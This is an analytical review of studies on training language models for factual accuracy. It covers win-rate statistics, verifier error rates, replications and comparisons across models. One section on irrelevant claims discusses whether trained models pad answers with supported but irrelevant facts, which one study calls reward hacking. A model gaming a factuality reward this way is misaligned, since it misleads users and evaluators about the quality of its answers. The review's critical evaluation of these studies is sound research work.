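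Newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, planted errors modeled on newspaper corrections and asked models to find the incorrect words. GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of only 52%. This task is harder than choosing between two answers, and journalists' mistakes, such as a wrong unit, differ from claims a model makes up. Still, the result suggests that a strong model reading without a search engine overlooks many errors.

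People also overlook factual errors. In the experiment by Findeis and colleagues, people picked the more accurate answer only about 63% of the time, partly because 18% of their verdicts were ties. The paper also cites evidence that an assertive tone affects how many errors people think an answer contains.

Even people who are looking for errors miss some. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier dataset labeled as factually consistent. Human reviewers judged possible errors flagged by a language model and found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries.

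Ordinary chatbot users have less reason to check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 cases from users' conversations and found factual claims in 12 responses, 9 of which had at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most errors. What users knew and believed also mattered. An expert in Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up, while someone who asked about COVID vaccines dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda.

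Human ratings of the factuality-trained models would still be valuable, but the main experiments don't include any. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say they left out human validation because of its cost, citing an estimate of $4 to check one answer. At that price, checking both models' answers would cost about $14,000 for all of the roughly 1,770 test prompts, or $1,600 for a sample of 200. Asking people which answer they prefer would be cheaper, but without search results or marked errors, they would miss much the same factual errors as the judge.

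### How the opponent and the prompts change a win rate

The same loss of quality can change a model's win rate by a large or small amount, depending on the opponent. A common method for analyzing pairwise comparisons assigns each model a fixed strength, and the difference in strength between two models sets the log-odds that one beats the other. Suppose training weakens a model so that it wins 45% of comparisons with its starting version. The table shows how its win rate against other opponents would change.

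| Win rate before training | Win rate after training |
|---|---|
| 50% (against its own starting version) | 45.0% |
| 54.7% (Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval) | 49.7% |
| 18.7% (Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard) | 15.8% |
| 95% (against a very weak opponent) | 94.0% |

A drop in quality that lowers the win rate by five points against an even opponent lowers it by only three on Arena-Hard and one against a very weak opponent. The Baidu team's reported win rates of about 95% against a pretrained model are therefore poor at detecting differences in quality.

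The same calculation allows a rough comparison of the two main experiments. After VeriScore training, Qwen3-8B fell from 54.7 to 42.2 on AlpacaEval, which corresponds to a win rate of about 38% against its starting model. Its loss on Arena-Hard corresponds to about 43%. With the binary reward, the results on both benchmarks correspond to about 49%. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the damage to continuous rewards. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found about the same damage before adding the relevance judge, with win rates of 43.5% for their precision reward and 36.9% for precision with a detail bonus.

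The choice of prompts can also hide a loss. A classifier from the FLAME experiments labels about 30% of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts as fact-seeking. If training lowered the win rate by ten points on those prompts and changed nothing else, the overall score would fall by three points, less than twice its standard error. The binary reward's stable AlpacaEval score is therefore compatible with a clear loss on fact-seeking prompts. Chen, Asai and colleagues could check this without new training by reporting win rates separately for fact-seeking and other prompts.

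The study by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues has the opposite limitation, since all its prompts ask for facts. Its weakest result, 47.1% on Factory-Hard, is also uncertain. *Only Say What You Know* reports that this set has 421 prompts, so the standard error is 2.4 points.

Length bias probably doesn't explain the overall win rate of 54.4%. The final model made about 40 claims per answer, compared with about 46 for the starting model, so its answers probably weren't longer. Answers grew during GRPO, but from the short answers produced by the supervised stage.

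After training with the binary reward, Qwen3-8B gave shorter answers on AlpacaEval and its raw win rate was unchanged, so correcting for length should have raised its score. The corrected score fell by 0.8 points instead. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, and this small difference may be noise in that estimate. For Arena-Hard, Chen, Asai and colleagues added their models to the public leaderboard and refitted the style correction, so those scores depend slightly on which other models are in the pool.

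### Five methods on one starting model

Amatya and colleagues compared five methods whose developers had tested them on different models with different measures. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, the recipe of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and FAITH, a 2026 method that tells the model in the prompt whether it probably knows the answer. All final training stages used LoRA adapters instead of changing all the model's weights. The trained models then wrote biographies and answered the fact-seeking prompts from AlpacaEval, and VeriScore checked each claim against ten search results.

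The table gives the number of supported claims per answer, precision, and precision after a language model removed claims that didn't address the prompt.

| Training | Biographies: supported claims | Precision (%) | Relevant claims only (%) | General questions: supported claims | Precision (%) | Relevant claims only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 19.9 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
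| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 18.2 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 18.1 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 20.8 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' recipe | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 17.6 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

Almost nothing improved significantly. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. On general questions its precision was only 10.1%, because Amatya and colleagues count an answer without claims as zero. Leaving those answers out would raise it to 78.1%, with no change in the answers themselves.

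The other significant gain was small. The recipe of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues raised F1@20 on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342 when only relevant claims counted. The gain was no longer significant with K set to 23 instead of 20.

The comparison fairly uses the same tests for every method, but it doesn't show each method at its best. The KnowRL and FAITH rewards suit short questions with a known answer, although FAITH is presented as a general method for improving factuality. FLAME is supposed to teach a model from its own answers, but here the supervised stage reused answers from Llama-2 70B. FLAME's training also failed to raise its own reward, which was slightly lower per thousand words than the starting model's, so this run can't show how helpfulness changes when training does raise the reward.

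The shared tests also include no win rates. Amatya and colleagues measured a win rate only in their separate replication of FLAME, and it was well below the published figure. Their other results are evidence about whether the methods improve accuracy, and only indirectly about whether they preserve helpfulness.

### What a run at a tenth of the length can refute

The replication of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' recipe differed from the original in several ways. The first version of the replication also left out the relevance term.

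| | Original | First repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 3,700 | 400 |
| Weights that training changes | all | small adapters |
| GPUs for training and sampling | 40 | 2 |
| Biographies: precision (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| Biographies: supported claims | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| General questions: precision (%) | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 |
| General questions: supported claims | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

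Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and the number of supported claims fell. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a much smaller gain before they evaluated the model. They say the result shows the effect of using a tenth of the training budget and doesn't test the method itself. A second run with the relevance term gave similar results.

The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, while single batches varied by as much as 0.9. Amatya and colleagues kept the original learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which may partly explain the small gain, because adapters usually need a higher rate than full training does.

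The model also didn't always write its reasoning and answer in the required format. It did so in 83% of biographies but only 60% of answers to general questions. In the remaining cases, it may have answered without first doing the reasoning about facts that the training is meant to improve.

This run therefore can't refute the claim that full training raises precision by more than 20 points, or that it does so without loss of helpfulness. It does show that the recipe gives no quick gain on modest hardware. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that reasoning and answers got much longer early in training and then leveled off, so a faithful run might show some change within 400 steps. Testing full training at 400 steps and adapters at 3,700 would show whether the adapters or the shorter run caused the different result.

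The second run gave one hint about helpfulness, which is that the relevance judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in only about a third of cases. But in this recipe the judge also writes the reference answer, so it may be biased toward its own writing.

The two groups also got different results for the untrained model. Its biography precision was 25.9% in one study and about 35% in the other, and its answers to general questions had about 31 supported claims in one and 20 in the other. Amatya and colleagues used more biographies, a 1,024-token limit and a different verifier setup, so only changes within each study are comparable.

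### Irrelevant claims and the verifier's mistakes

Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' recipe, and present this as evidence of reward hacking. But the rate ranges from 36% to 46% across the methods that produce long answers, so this model is at the low end. The result shows that VeriScore gives credit for irrelevant claims, but it doesn't show that the recipe's reward produces more of them.

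Counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. For the same recipe, precision fell by 4 points on biographies, compared with 7 for the starting model, and by 15 points on general questions, compared with 13. Any tendency to pad therefore appeared only on general questions, where the model was two points less precise than the starting model when only relevant claims were counted.

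These drops are probably overestimates. In the audit of 300 claims, two authors labeled 50 claims from each model without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed, they confirmed nearly all of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. A filter that matched their judgment would lower precision by perhaps half as much.

The same audit found that VeriScore regularly rejects supported claims, which also affects the published gains in accuracy. The task is difficult for people too, since the two annotators agreed about support on only 78% of claims. Among the claims they agreed on, the search results supported 35% of those VeriScore had rejected and 97% of those it had accepted. The annotators counted inconclusive evidence as no support, so the rejections of supported claims were errors in judging the evidence, not just cases where evidence was missing.

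If those error rates held for every model, the true share of supported claims would be about

0.35 + 0.62 × measured precision

The average gain that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report, from 45.0% to 68.1%, would then shrink from 23 points to about 14. Training removed a net 11 claims per answer that were judged unsupported, and about four of these would actually have had support. This estimate is rough, because Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for verification and the audit deliberately balanced accepted and rejected claims. But it suggests that some of the apparent reduction in hallucination was a loss of correct information.

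Changing the evidence can also change which model looks better. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produce long answers. The model trained with the recipe of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues went from scoring slightly below the starting model to scoring significantly above it. The extracted claims also varied when the same answers were scored twice, and the two lists were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

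### Both main rewards on five models

Luo and colleagues trained five models with each of the two main rewards, as baselines for their own method. They measured F1, precision and recall on five sets of fact-seeking prompts, with GPT-5 as the verifier. Each cell in the table gives the score before training, after training with the VeriScore reward, and after training with the binary reward.

| Model | F1 | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
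|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 / 59.9 / 59.7 | 55.1 / 55.5 / 54.9 | 75.0 / 73.4 / 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 / 65.2 / 65.8 | 60.2 / 60.3 / 62.7 | 79.4 / 78.0 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 / 69.2 / 68.5 | 62.7 / 64.9 / 63.8 | 79.9 / 81.1 / 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 / 59.5 / 60.1 | 56.4 / 54.4 / 54.6 | 63.2 / 73.5 / 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 / 68.0 / 68.1 | 62.9 / 63.0 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 80.6 / 81.0 |

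F1 barely changed for the two smaller Qwen models but rose by more than six points for Llama-3.1-8B. That gain came entirely from recall. Llama made about a fifth more supported claims at the same precision, so its higher F1 came with about a fifth more unsupported claims, not fewer. On Factory-Hard, where precision fell from 58.9% to about 50%, unsupported claims roughly doubled under both rewards.

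Luo and colleagues' results for the smaller Qwen models conflict with those of Chen, Asai and colleagues. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiment, the binary reward raised Qwen3-8B's biography precision from 23.8% to 54.2%. Luo and colleagues used the same model and the same kind of reward, also on biographies, and precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%.

The choice of F1 can't explain the conflict, because precision didn't improve either. The published result would also have raised F1, since biographies lost more than half their claims but almost none of the correct ones. F1 would rise from about 44 to 73 with K set to 10, and from about 35 to 51 with K set to 20.

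The amount of training is a more likely explanation. Luo and colleagues give the learning rates, batch sizes and epochs for their own method, but not the number of steps or the KL weight for the two baselines. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained for about 2,000 steps and chose a KL weight for each model. A short run or a strong KL penalty would leave a model close to where it started, as happened with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

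The training prompts may also matter. Luo and colleagues took the prompts for their own method from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions that ask for simple explanations, and probably used the same source for the baselines. A model that already answers such questions without contradicting the evidence would earn the binary reward every time and learn little from it. But different prompts are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models trained by Chen, Asai and colleagues improved greatly on biographies even though few of their WildChat prompts probably asked for them.

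Llama's gain probably has the same cause under both rewards. For all five models, the F1 scores under the two rewards differ by less than a point, even though the VeriScore reward includes a bonus for detail and the binary reward gives no credit for extra claims. Only the Llama models went through an extra supervised stage that taught them to reason before answering. If their starting scores come from before that stage, the stage could account for much of the gain. Amatya and colleagues likewise found that the supervised stage had more effect on a model's answers than the reinforcement learning that followed. Llama also started with lower recall, which left more room for improvement.

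Luo and colleagues call recall "helpfulness", but it counts any supported claim, including irrelevant ones. They also tested open-ended chat for fluency, coherence and accuracy, but they used those results to compare their method with the baselines, which doesn't show whether either reward made a model more or less helpful than it was before training. The small drop in recall for the two smaller Qwen models is also weak evidence that the rewards are harmless, because training barely changed those models' accuracy.
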